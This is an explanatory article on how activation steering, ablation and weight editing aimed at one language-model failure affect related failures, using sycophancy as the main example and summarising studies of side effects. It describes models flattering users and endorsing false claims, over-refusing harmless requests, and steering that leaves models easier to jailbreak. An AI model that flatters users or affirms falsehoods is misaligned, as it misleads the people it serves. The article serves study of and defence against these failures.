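# Predicting which related failures an interpretability-based fix will also cover

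## Interpretability-based fixes and what it means to cover a second failure

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work is descriptive, but some of it also lets researchers change the network. Once they have found the internal activity that accompanies an unwanted behaviour in a language model, they can often change the behaviour by adding to that activity, removing it, or altering the part of the network that produces it. Researchers usually build such a fix to correct one specific failure, and its effect on other failures is harder to predict.

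Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user writes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for its own answer. The model replies that the user is brilliant and that 18 − 12 is 5. It has both endorsed a false sum and flattered the user. Suppose a developer finds the internal activity associated with endorsing false claims, suppresses it, and confirms that the model now corrects most false sums. Should the developer expect the model to flatter users less as well?

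There is a decent argument that a fix for sycophantic agreement would also reduce flattery. Both behaviours please the user, so training that rewards a model for pleasing people could have produced a single disposition behind them, and weakening it would weaken both. But the model may equally have learned the two behaviours separately, and they may share little beyond the name "sycophancy". Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could change each behaviour with little effect on the other, favour separate mechanisms. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, also warn that a fix can over-correct, making a model needlessly adversarial so that it stops agreeing with users who are right.

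A *failure type* is a named class of unwanted model behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false claim. The *target failure* is the failure type that the developer built the fix to correct, here false agreement. A *neighbouring failure* is one that the developer did not use in building the fix but that someone has reason to think is related to the target, here flattery. A *side effect* is any change the fix makes to behaviour other than the target failure, whether welcome, such as less flattery, or unwelcome, such as a new reluctance to accept true claims.

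These questions have become more practical as interpretability has moved closer to use. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because recent misbehaviour by AI systems has created a need to trace its causes. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Fixes often target a single failure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), for example, Claude retrained other models against ten categories of failure, one category at a time.

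### Finding a direction and acting on it

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the result further. Each block computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the old one, so the list is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and the numbers in it the model's activations. The model uses the total after the last layer to compute the probability of each possible next token.

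Activations last only while the model is processing a particular text. The weights are fixed numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer adds to the residual stream. Because layers only add to this stream, anything a researcher inserts at a middle layer reaches all the later layers.

An activation can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A *direction* is an arrow in that space that goes with some behaviour. The usual way to find one is to take a difference in means. The researcher collects one set of texts in which the behaviour occurs and another in which it does not, runs the model on both, records the activation *h* at a chosen layer and token, averages each set, and subtracts:

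*w* = (mean of *h* with the behaviour) − (mean of *h* without it)

If activations had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without it, the direction would be (2, 0), meaning that flattery shows up only in the first entry. Dividing *w* by its length gives a unit direction *u*, which has length 1.

The direction depends heavily on the texts used to compute it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions and made the two texts in each pair identical except for the letter of the chosen answer, so that what the texts had in common would cancel in the subtraction. Anything that doesn't cancel stays in the direction, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour. If every example of false agreement also contained a compliment, the direction would include both, and a fix built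 on it might reduce flattery only because the examples contained it. Vennemeyer and colleagues guarded against this by varying the truth of the user's claim and the presence of praise independently.

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + α*u*

The number α sets the strength, with positive values pushing the model towards the behaviour and negative values pushing it away. Panickssery and colleagues prompted Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. When they added the sycophancy direction with α = 2, the model called this a great idea. With α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet and explained that desserts are high in sugar, calories and fat.

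Stronger steering does not reliably produce a larger effect. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text. Chen and colleagues tested three earlier steering methods on sycophancy and found that, for all three, the average correlation between strength and intended effect was slightly negative. On one model, honesty rose at moderate strength, fell sharply at higher values and then partly recovered. A steering result therefore holds only for the direction, layer and strength tested, and a developer who changes any of these has to measure again.

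*Ablation* removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

Here *h*·*u* is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It measures how far the activation extends along *u*, and ablation sets that amount to zero. Ablation can also remove a *subspace*, the set of activations spanned by several directions. The formula is then *h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*, where the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit directions that span the subspace. Researchers also use "ablation" for replacing the output of a whole component, such as an attention block, with zeros or with an average.

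Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, even in replies where the failure was never going to occur. Ablation instead removes the activation's existing component along the direction, which may be large in one reply and close to zero in another, and it has no strength to tune. It can still overshoot, because that component may not normally be zero in replies without the failure.

Steering and ablation work only while the researcher applies them. *Editing* changes chosen weights, so the change in behaviour is permanent and carries over to every copy of the model, along with any side effects. Some edits reproduce the other two methods. Building the constant α*u* into a layer's weights amounts to steering at that layer, and changing the weights so that no part of the network can write along *u* amounts to ablating *u* throughout. Other edits retrain a small set of weights that researchers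 have linked to the failure.

### Measuring coverage

*Coverage* is the share of a neighbouring failure's rate that a fix removes without degrading the model's output in general:

coverage = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

*Relative coverage* is coverage divided by the share of the target failure that the fix removes. If the developer's fix cuts false agreement from 50% of replies to 10% and flattery from 40% to 30%, it removes 80% of the target failure and 25% of the neighbouring one. Coverage is then 25%, and relative coverage is 25/80, or about 0.31. If flattery had instead risen to 50%, coverage would have been −25%.

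A developer deciding whether to ship the model cares about coverage, because it measures the improvement users will see. Relative coverage is more useful for working out whether two failures share a cause. For example, a fix that removes a fifth of the target failure and a fifth of the neighbouring one has a relative coverage of 1, which suggests that the two share a cause, even though the fix is too weak to rely on.

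Without the condition about general output, a model that produces gibberish would score 100%, because its output contains no flattery. Panickssery and colleagues checked for this kind of damage with questions from all 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem-solving, and found no significant effect on performance.

Coverage is also hard to interpret when the starting rate is low. A rise from 1% to 2% is a coverage of −100%, but it may rest on only a handful of replies. In the controlled tests of Vennemeyer and colleagues, the unsteered model almost never endorsed a false claim, because they had kept only questions it demonstrably knew the answer to. They therefore steered it *towards* false agreement and measured what else rose. Such an experiment can show whether two behaviours move together. Using it to estimate the share of existing flattery that a fix would remove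 requires assuming that pushing a behaviour down has the opposite effects of pushing it up, and the trouble Chen and colleagues had with steering strength is a reason to doubt that.

Other studies do not count rates at all. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, had a separate language model score each reply on a four-point scale for 67 behaviours, and they report changes in the score. Such changes tell us which way a neighbouring behaviour moved and roughly how strongly, but they do not convert into coverage. (The vocabulary differs as well: Ong and colleagues call the behaviour they steer the "source" and every behaviour they measure a "target".)

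### Four kinds of transfer

When researchers report that a fix "generalises", they may mean that it also works on new prompts, other failure types, differently trained versions of the same model, or other models. Evidence for one kind of generalisation is weak evidence for the others.

Transfer to new prompts keeps the failure and the model fixed and changes the wording or setting. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, then inserted instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering tended to work well with these instructions on the same question sets where it had worked well without them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. But these results average over the inputs in each set. On several sets, steering moved almost half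 of the individual inputs the wrong way, even without the inserted instructions.

Tan and colleagues also define relative steerability, a ratio that is easy to confuse with relative coverage. It is the effect of a direction borrowed from another prompt setting divided by the effect of a direction made for the current setting. It therefore compares two fixes on the same problem, while relative coverage compares how a single fix affects two different problems.

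Coverage concerns whether a fix transfers to other types of failure. A fix's effect on other behaviours can be larger than its intended effect. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), directions for five traits, including persistence and deference, all mainly made the model more autonomous. The persistence direction moved measured autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and measured persistence by only 0.52. In the sycophancy case, by contrast, the behaviours could be changed independently, so it is hard to defend a general rule that fixes are narrow or that they are broad.

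Another kind of transfer is between differently trained versions of one model, such as a chat model before and after an update. The versions share an architecture and most of their training history, so a researcher can add a direction computed from one version to the other without modifying it. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, computed directions from the version of Llama 2 without chat training to test transfer. But the further training may have changed what the direction does.

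Unrelated models do not share coordinates. The twelfth entry in one model's list has nothing to do with the twelfth entry in another's, and the lists may differ in length, so the direction has to be translated. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, ran the same 300 prompts through every model and described each direction by how closely it matched the activation for each prompt. They compared the results using *cosine similarity*, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely two directions point the same way. Directions for the same behaviour had a mean cosine similarity of 0.79 across the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma. Translated directions could also steer a model that had supplied none of the labelled examples, raising its refusal rate by as much as 46 percentage points.

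Simpler translations have also had some success. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering directions can be transferred between models whose activations differ in length, provided that the models' output spaces have similar orientations. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), transferred directions were much more reliable at making a model answer in some languages than in others. All of this work concerns one behaviour at a time, so a direction for false agreement could work in ten models without affecting flattery in any of them.

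### What geometry alone would predict

If behaviours correspond to directions, a developer can make a first guess about coverage without running the fix. Let *u* be the unit direction of the target failure, *v* the unit direction of the neighbouring failure, and *c* = *u*·*v* the cosine between them.

For ablation, suppose an activation of size *s* lies entirely along the neighbouring direction, so that *h* = *sv*. Its reading along *u* is *sc*, so ablating *u* subtracts *sc* times *u*. Since *u* has a reading of *c* along *v*, this lowers the reading along *v* from *s* to *s* − *sc*², or *s*(1 − *c*²), which removes a share *c*² of it. Because the cosine is squared, −0.8 gives the same result as 0.8.

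Steering instead adds α*u*, which changes the reading along *v* by α*c*. The developer makes α negative to suppress the target failure, so the neighbouring reading falls if *c* is positive and rises if *c* is negative.

| Cosine *c* | Share of an activation along *v* that ablating *u* removes | Change in the reading along *v* when steering lowers the reading along *u* by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% | −0.8 |
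| 0.3 | 9% | −0.3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| −0.3 | 9% | +0.3 |
| −0.8 | 64% | +0.8 |

On this account, the choice of method matters most for failures that are only moderately related. If two failures' directions have a cosine of 0.3, which is far higher than two random directions would have in a space of several thousand dimensions, steering against the target failure moves the related failure's reading three-tenths as far as the target's, while ablation barely changes it. If the directions oppose each other, steering against one failure strengthens the other.

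The claim that ablation ignores the sign of the cosine assumes that an activation lies along a single direction, which real activations seldom do. If a reply involves both failures, with *h* = *u* + *v* and a cosine of −0.5, ablation raises the reading along *v* from 0.5 to 0.75, because the target's activity had been partly cancelling the neighbour's.

The arithmetic is certain only for activations at the layer where the developer intervenes. That it also predicts behaviour is a hypothesis, which could fail because later layers may not respond to the reduced reading, may amplify it, or may rebuild what the fix removed. Vennemeyer and colleagues caution that two features can lie in different directions without the model using them independently, so even a cosine of zero does not guarantee that an agreement fix will leave flattery unchanged. Cosine is also symmetric, so it predicts that an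 agreement fix will affect flattery as much as a flattery fix affects agreement, but the actual effects may differ. In measurements by Ong and colleagues, cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

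## Steering one behaviour and measuring many others

Because geometry predicts side effects poorly, the alternative is to measure them. A researcher applies one fix, scores the model's replies for many behaviours, and sees which scores change. Repeating this for each behaviour gives a *cross-effect matrix*, a table with a row for every behaviour steered and a column for every behaviour measured. A developer who had this table for their own model and the failures they cared about could look up which related failures a fix was likely to reduce.

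Ong and colleagues built three of these matrices, one each for Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, which are open models from Google, and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. (The last number in each name gives the size in billions of weights.)

### Computing one entry

The 67 behaviours fall into seven groups: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. Individual behaviours include empathy, thoroughness, the use of analogies and strictness in refusing risky requests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a single middle layer. They kept a behaviour as a row only if steering moved its own score the intended way, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. The other behaviours stayed in the panel as columns.

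A behaviour can appear only when the prompt gives the model a reason to show it. A request to fix a sorting function, for example, gives it no reason to show empathy. Ong and colleagues therefore used 96 prompts, in six sets of 16, covering ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

They next looked for the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and chose five evenly spaced strengths within it. The model wrote four replies to each prompt at each strength, and the judge, a model called Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply for every behaviour, nearly always on the four-point scale. For each prompt and each measured behaviour, they then fitted a straight line through the 20 scores. Its slope is

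slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)*s* / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where *s* is the score of a reply written at strength α and ᾱ is the average strength. The matrix entry is the average of the 96 slopes. To compare rows, Ong and colleagues multiply the entry by the width of the range, which gives the total change in score from the lowest strength to the highest.

Suppose the strengths run from −2 to 2 and the average scores for some behaviour are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is then 0.1 per unit of strength, and the total change is 0.4 points. A developer who wants to suppress the steered behaviour can reverse the entry's sign, but the result is only roughly right. Depending on the model, a test for curvature rejected the straight line for 12% to 23% of the prompts behind the significant entries, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But a curve fitted the scores only slightly better than a line did, so the erratic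 response to steering strength that Chen and colleagues reported seems to have been a minor problem within these ranges.

Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 off-diagonal entries, so at the usual 5% threshold about 170 would look significant by chance even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold until the expected share of false positives among the flagged entries is below 5%. They also steered with random directions to check whether any disturbance of the activations would move the scores. Even at 7.5 times the normal strength, the scores moved by only about 0.007 points. This check covered only six cells and one random seed, but the shift was far smaller than the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, which was about 0.1 points.

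### How often behaviours move together

Side effects turned out to be common.

| Model | Behaviours steered | Share of pairs with a significant effect | Other behaviours changed per behaviour steered | Pairs with opposite effects in the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52 | 33% | about 22 | 39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 49% | about 32 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 50% | about 33 | 53 |

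Most of these effects were modest. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and on Gemma-3-4B only 7% exceeded half a point. A few were much larger. For example, steering that model to give clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative, or tendency to offer unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. Some behaviours also had far more side effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

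Based on these figures, a developer who knows nothing else about two behaviours can start by assuming a one-in-three to one-in-two chance that steering the first will detectably change the second. Any change will probably be small.

Many of the side effects are also versions of a single effect. About 64% of the variance in each matrix follows one pattern, which Ong and colleagues describe as elaborate versus terse. Initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in stages are at one end, and minimal answers and punchy copy are at the other. A direction for initiative and a direction for explaining policies both make the model write fuller answers, which raise a dozen other scores. One measure of the number of independent patterns gave 4.6 to 4.9 for the three matrices, compared with 23 to 26 when their entries were shuffled.

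Steering makes the content itself more or less elaborate. Ong and colleagues ran several tests to check whether the judge was instead giving long replies higher scores for everything. If it were, the same pattern should dominate its scores for ordinary, unsteered replies, but the leading pattern there explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. Changes in length accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the matrix, and the pattern remained after they removed the effect of length from the scores.

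However, between 43% and 50% of the individual significant effects are due more to something other than the elaborate-versus-terse pattern. For four core safety behaviours, the pattern accounted for a little over 40% of the squared effect on the Gemma models and 60% on Qwen. Correcting a fix for its influence on elaboration would therefore remove more of its safety side effects on Qwen than on Gemma.

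The size of a side effect depended much more on the behaviour measured than on the behaviour steered. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. So some behaviours shift under almost any intervention. If flattery falls after a fix for false agreement, the developer should check whether it also falls after fixes unrelated to agreement before claiming that the fix covers flattery.

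### Effects that differ by direction

The effect of steering one behaviour on another often differed from the effect in the reverse direction. Ong and colleagues found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where steering either behaviour significantly changed the other. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A plausible explanation, which they did not test, is that an exhaustive answer has room to mention what is unknown, while an answer focused on uncertainty covers less of the topic.

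When Ong and colleagues tested each pair as a whole, the reversals held up for all 39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 they could test on Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 on Qwen. This suggests the reversals are not just noise from picking odd cases out of a big table.

A fix for incomplete answers might also reduce overconfidence, while a fix for overconfidence makes answers less complete. How the two failures are related therefore depends on which one the developer is trying to fix. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot be used to predict both effects correctly.

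### Fixes aimed at safety failures

Most of the 67 behaviours are ordinary features of a reply. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) steers fewer behaviours, but most of those it measures are failures. Its 18 datasets are grouped into nine "perspectives": refusal, explicit bias, implicit bias, intrinsic hallucination, extrinsic hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity and normative judgement. Social behaviours include sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, posing as human and trying to keep the user talking. Epistemic integrity covers common misconceptions and quietly changing a user's meaning when rephrasing their words.

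They tested five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two are forms of ablation. DIM removes a difference-in-means direction, while ACE resets the activation's component along that direction to an average taken from the examples. The other three methods add a direction. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the method of Panickssery and colleagues. PCA uses the direction along which the example activations vary most. LAT does the same with differences between randomly paired activations, and adds directions at several layers.

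Siu and colleagues summarise each fix with two numbers. Writing *y* for the score on a dataset before the fix and *y*′ for the score after it, they define

effectiveness = average over the target's datasets of (*y*′ − *y*) / (1 − *y*)

entanglement = √(average over all other datasets of (*y*′ − *y*)²)

On most of the datasets, the score is the share of replies without the failure, so 1 − *y* is the failure rate and effectiveness is the share of that rate the fix removes. This is the same calculation as coverage, applied to the target failure. Entanglement is less convenient for judging coverage. It uses absolute rather than relative changes, so that a small shift on a nearly perfect score does not look large, and it squares them, which discards their sign. A fix that cuts sycophancy by 10 points and raises product favouritism by 10 therefore has an entanglement of 10 points, the same as a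 fix that makes both worse by 10.

Siu and colleagues also separate harmful changes from beneficial ones. Of 990 changes outside the steered perspective, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, and they account for 84% of the total squared change. The table below gives the typical size of each kind, in percentage points, averaged over the methods and the three models.

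| Measured | Hallucination fixes: harmful | Hallucination fixes: beneficial | Bias fixes: harmful | Bias fixes: beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | – | – | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Bias | 2.6 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Social behaviours | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Epistemic integrity | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Commonsense morality | 6.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Fixes that also help a neighbouring failure are therefore not rare, although some of the 343 improvements will be noise. But a developer can learn little about any particular fix from the average. Bias fixes, for example, reduced and worsened hallucination by almost the same amount.

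Whether a fix for extrinsic hallucination also reduces intrinsic hallucination can depend on the steering method. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text the model has been given, and an extrinsic one asserts something that neither that text nor the training data supports. On Llama-3.1-8B, both CAA and PCA improved accuracy on the extrinsic questions by roughly 50% over the baseline, but PCA reduced intrinsic hallucination while CAA increased it. Both methods add a direction at a single layer, and the layers chosen were close together, so a fairly small difference in how the direction was found and applied was enough to reverse the side effect.

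However, Llama's accuracy on the extrinsic validation questions was at most 15% with every method, so a 50% relative gain is probably five percentage points or less. Siu and colleagues suggest that their results may arise because the methods pick up different amounts of unrelated variation, but they say their data cannot distinguish this from other explanations.

The side effects were more consistent in which behaviours they affected. Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, whichever failure the fix targeted, and the largest drop in a social behaviour was 76%. Reasoning always changed by less than 2%. Suppressing refusal altered nearly every other perspective, and its most consistent effect was to make social behaviours worse. A developer who tested a fix only on knowledge and reasoning would have missed almost all of these side effects.

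The social results are also among the least certain. Each behaviour has only about 110 prompts, and the GPT-4o judge agrees moderately with people on these behaviours (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Siu and colleagues advise reading the social results as trends.

Failures that seem related also did not always improve together. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards better moral judgements worked with both CAA and ACE, and it reduced intrinsic hallucination as well. But it increased extrinsic hallucination and both kinds of bias. The increase in bias would have been hard to predict, since most people would not expect a model to stereotype more when it judges ethical dilemmas better.

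### Steering only on some prompts

By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on everyday instructions too much. Dropping this filter made the fixes stronger on some targets but often more than doubled entanglement. They also tried *conditional steering*, which applies the fix only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference direction. For hallucination, this was usually the most effective setting and added only minor entanglement.

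Conditional steering did not work everywhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, using it against intrinsic hallucination still left the model easier to jailbreak, more explicitly biased and worse at moral judgements. The bias prompts looked so much like the everyday instructions used for calibration that the condition triggered steering too often. On Qwen-2.5-7B, using conditional steering to reduce implicit bias (measured by stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions) could increase explicit bias (measured by agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups).

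Conditional steering limits welcome side effects as well as unwelcome ones. If the fix for false agreement switches on only when a user states a fact, it cannot reduce flattery when a user shares a poem. To cover several failures with one fix, a developer would need a condition that includes all the prompts where those failures occur, which would bring back some of the side effects the condition was meant to prevent.

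### Three kinds of specificity

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), sort these checks into three kinds. *General specificity* means that a fix preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. *Control specificity* means that it preserves behaviours closely related to the target. *Robust specificity* means that it still preserves those related behaviours when the prompts change, for instance to jailbreaks, which are designed to get around the model's safety training. They reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks. Eight had tested general specificity, two had tested control specificity, and none had tested robust specificity.

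In their own experiment, they tried to reduce over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted to preserve a related behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. They tested five methods on four models of up to 8 billion weights, and built each fix using explicit examples or constraints intended to preserve those refusals.

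On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference-in-means fix raised compliance with the harmless requests from 84% to 92%. The model's safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.93, a change that was not statistically significant. When Goyal and Daumé put a jailbreak in front of the same kind of request, the fix lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.27. The model's general abilities barely changed.

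If the failure rate is one minus the safety score, coverage under jailbreaks is (0.45 − 0.73)/0.45, or −62%. On plain requests it is (0.03 − 0.07)/0.03, or −133%. The second figure is much less informative because the starting failure rate is only 0.03.

Jailbreak robustness fell for every method on every model. Goyal and Daumé compared the activations of different kinds of request and found that those of jailbroken harmful requests were close to those of harmless ones. A direction that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will then also act on the jailbroken ones. This explanation fits their plots, but they did not test it by intervening. Either way, a neighbouring failure can look unaffected only because the test prompts were too easy.

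Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found something similar with a milder change of prompts. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models, using 15 measures of intended effects, side effects and reliability. When they switched the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the intended effect often remained, but the side effects tended to get worse, especially the loss of fluency and relevance.

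They also found that stronger steering generally increased side effects along with the intended effect. No activation steering method on either model produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage overall. Intervening on a model's internals therefore does not by itself make a fix more precise than prompting.

### What a moved score can mean

The main difficulty with all these panels is that a score can change for reasons unrelated to the failure it is meant to measure. The elaborate-versus-terse pattern is one such reason. Shorter replies have less room for compliments, invented details and unwanted advice, so a fix that only made the model terse could appear to cover several failures.

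The direction may also be mislabelled. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one direction for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They derived each direction from the difference between telling a model to apply the framework and asking it neutrally for a decision with reasons. They scored every reply for both frameworks on a scale from 0 to 1.

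In three open models, prompting clearly separated the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks, raising the requested framework's score and lowering the other's. The steering directions moved both scores alike. At the highest strength in the main experiment, swapping the Kantian direction for the utilitarian one changed either score by at most a few hundredths of a point, and the two directions sometimes produced identical replies. Only 5% to 8% of each direction's squared length distinguished the frameworks. Most of the rest resembled a generic instruction to apply some ethical theory.

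A researcher who had steered with the Kantian direction alone would have seen utilitarian reasoning rise too, and might have concluded that the model handles both with one mechanism. Comparing against random directions would not have helped, because a random direction doesn't encode a request to apply an ethical theory. The problem came from the contrast used to build the direction. It does not always arise, since Xu and Sun used the same procedure to separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, but it could easily affect sycophancy. A direction built by contrasting "agree with the user" with a neutral instruction might mostly encode attention to the user's opinions. Steering with it would then change flattery whether or not agreement and flattery share a cause.

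The choice of behaviours also limits the conclusions. Ong and colleagues measured few outright failures. The closest they came to measuring false agreement was measuring its opposite, willingness to push back on a false premise, and they did not measure flattery. Their figure of 33% to 50% describes pairs drawn from a general list that includes behaviours such as analogies and writing tests for code, so we cannot tell from it whether failures that people believe are related move together more often. Siu and colleagues measured more failures but steered only a few of them. For example, they never steered sycophancy, so their results show how other fixes affect it but not what a sycophancy fix would do.

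Language models also did much of the scoring. Ong and colleagues compared two judges and found that they agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but agreement with a person was much less reliable. One of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.30 to a perfect 1 for detecting harmful intent, and it reached their threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours. For most of these behaviours, it is therefore unclear whether the judges' scores measure what the label describes.

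Finally, the models are small, with at most 12 billion weights, and results varied even among them. Siu and colleagues found that steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour also brought out a second, but only if the model had been through a stage of training called "formation fine-tuning". The experiment was small, with ten questions per condition, but it suggests that a cross-effect matrix may go out of date when a developer retrains the model. Replacing it would take a lot of work, since each of the matrices from Ong and colleagues took about 128,000 replies, all scored for 67 behaviours.

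## Splitting sycophancy into types and fixing one at a time

To find out whether two failures are separate, a developer needs only four entries from such a matrix: the effect of each of two fixes on each failure. If each fix changes its target but not the other failure, the result is a *double dissociation*. Psychologists have argued for decades about what one can infer from this pattern, and many of their conclusions apply to sycophancy.

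### A test from the study of brain injuries

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. As Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010), Teuber was asking whether the brain's temporal lobes deal specifically with vision. Damage there makes it harder for patients to tell things apart by sight. If the same patients can still tell things apart by touch, that might only mean the visual task is more easily disrupted. Teuber therefore also wanted a patient with damage elsewhere who had trouble telling things apart by touch but not by sight.

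Cognitive neuropsychology, which studies patients with brain injuries to learn how the normal mind works, took up the idea. In the 1960s, the leading view was that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The case of HM fitted this view, since after surgery he could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, did not fit it, because he learned new material normally even though he could recall only the first of two digits. The two cases form a double dissociation, and they moved psychologists towards models with a separate route into long-term memory.

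In a language model, the fix corresponds to the injury. Researchers have it easier than neuropsychologists because they can apply both fixes to the same model, at any strength, and then undo them. But Teuber's worry still applies. If a fix removes most false agreement but doesn't affect flattery, the two may still share a mechanism, and flattery may just be harder to remove. A second fix that removes flattery without affecting false agreement would rule out that explanation.

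Differences in the amount of damage can also make one system look like two. Suppose one system handles two tasks, and performance on task A holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task B declines steadily. A mildly injured patient will do better on A than on B, and a badly injured patient will do better on B than on A. Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, recommends comparing the patients with each other on the same task. For fixes, this means that the agreement fix must reduce false agreement more than the flattery fix does, and the flattery fix must reduce flattery more than the agreement fix does. If the fixes differed only in strength, the stronger one would reduce both behaviors more.

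Even a result that passes this test doesn't prove that two failures are completely separate. Davies describes the argument as an inference to the best explanation, and other explanations are possible. The two systems may share some parts, or both tasks may use all the same parts but depend on them to different degrees. Plaut, in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), examined a double dissociation between reading concrete and abstract words in a damaged neural network that had no separable components. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), argues that Plaut's result differs from his own findings mainly in terminology, and that many such results come from confounds such as how often each word appeared in training. However, he too found that damage spread across a network without modules could separate common irregular words from rare regular ones.

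Partial overlap matters most for coverage. If two failures share some mechanisms but not others, a fix that acts on the shared ones could reduce both failures, even though other fixes can change each one separately.

### False agreement, true agreement and flattery

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for this pattern among three behaviours. They define two of them by comparing the user's claim with the model's answer and the truth. For the sum 18 − 12, the possibilities are:

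| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement: the user claims 6, the model answers 6 | Sycophantic agreement: the user claims 5, the model answers 5 |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement: the user claims 5, the model answers 6 | Incorrect disagreement: the user claims 6, the model answers 5 |

The third behaviour, sycophantic praise, can accompany any of these answers. Whether praise is excessive is usually a matter of judgement, so the user was introduced as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, for whom a compliment on subtracting 12 from 18 would be excessive.

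Vennemeyer and colleagues counted a model as knowing an answer only if it met two conditions when asked the question neutrally. The correct answer's log-probability had to be at least 1 higher than the next most likely answer's, making it at least about 2.7 times as likely, and at least 40 of 50 sampled answers had to be correct.

They then computed a direction for each behaviour at every layer, using nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose partway back from layer 30. The cosine similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, showed the same general pattern.

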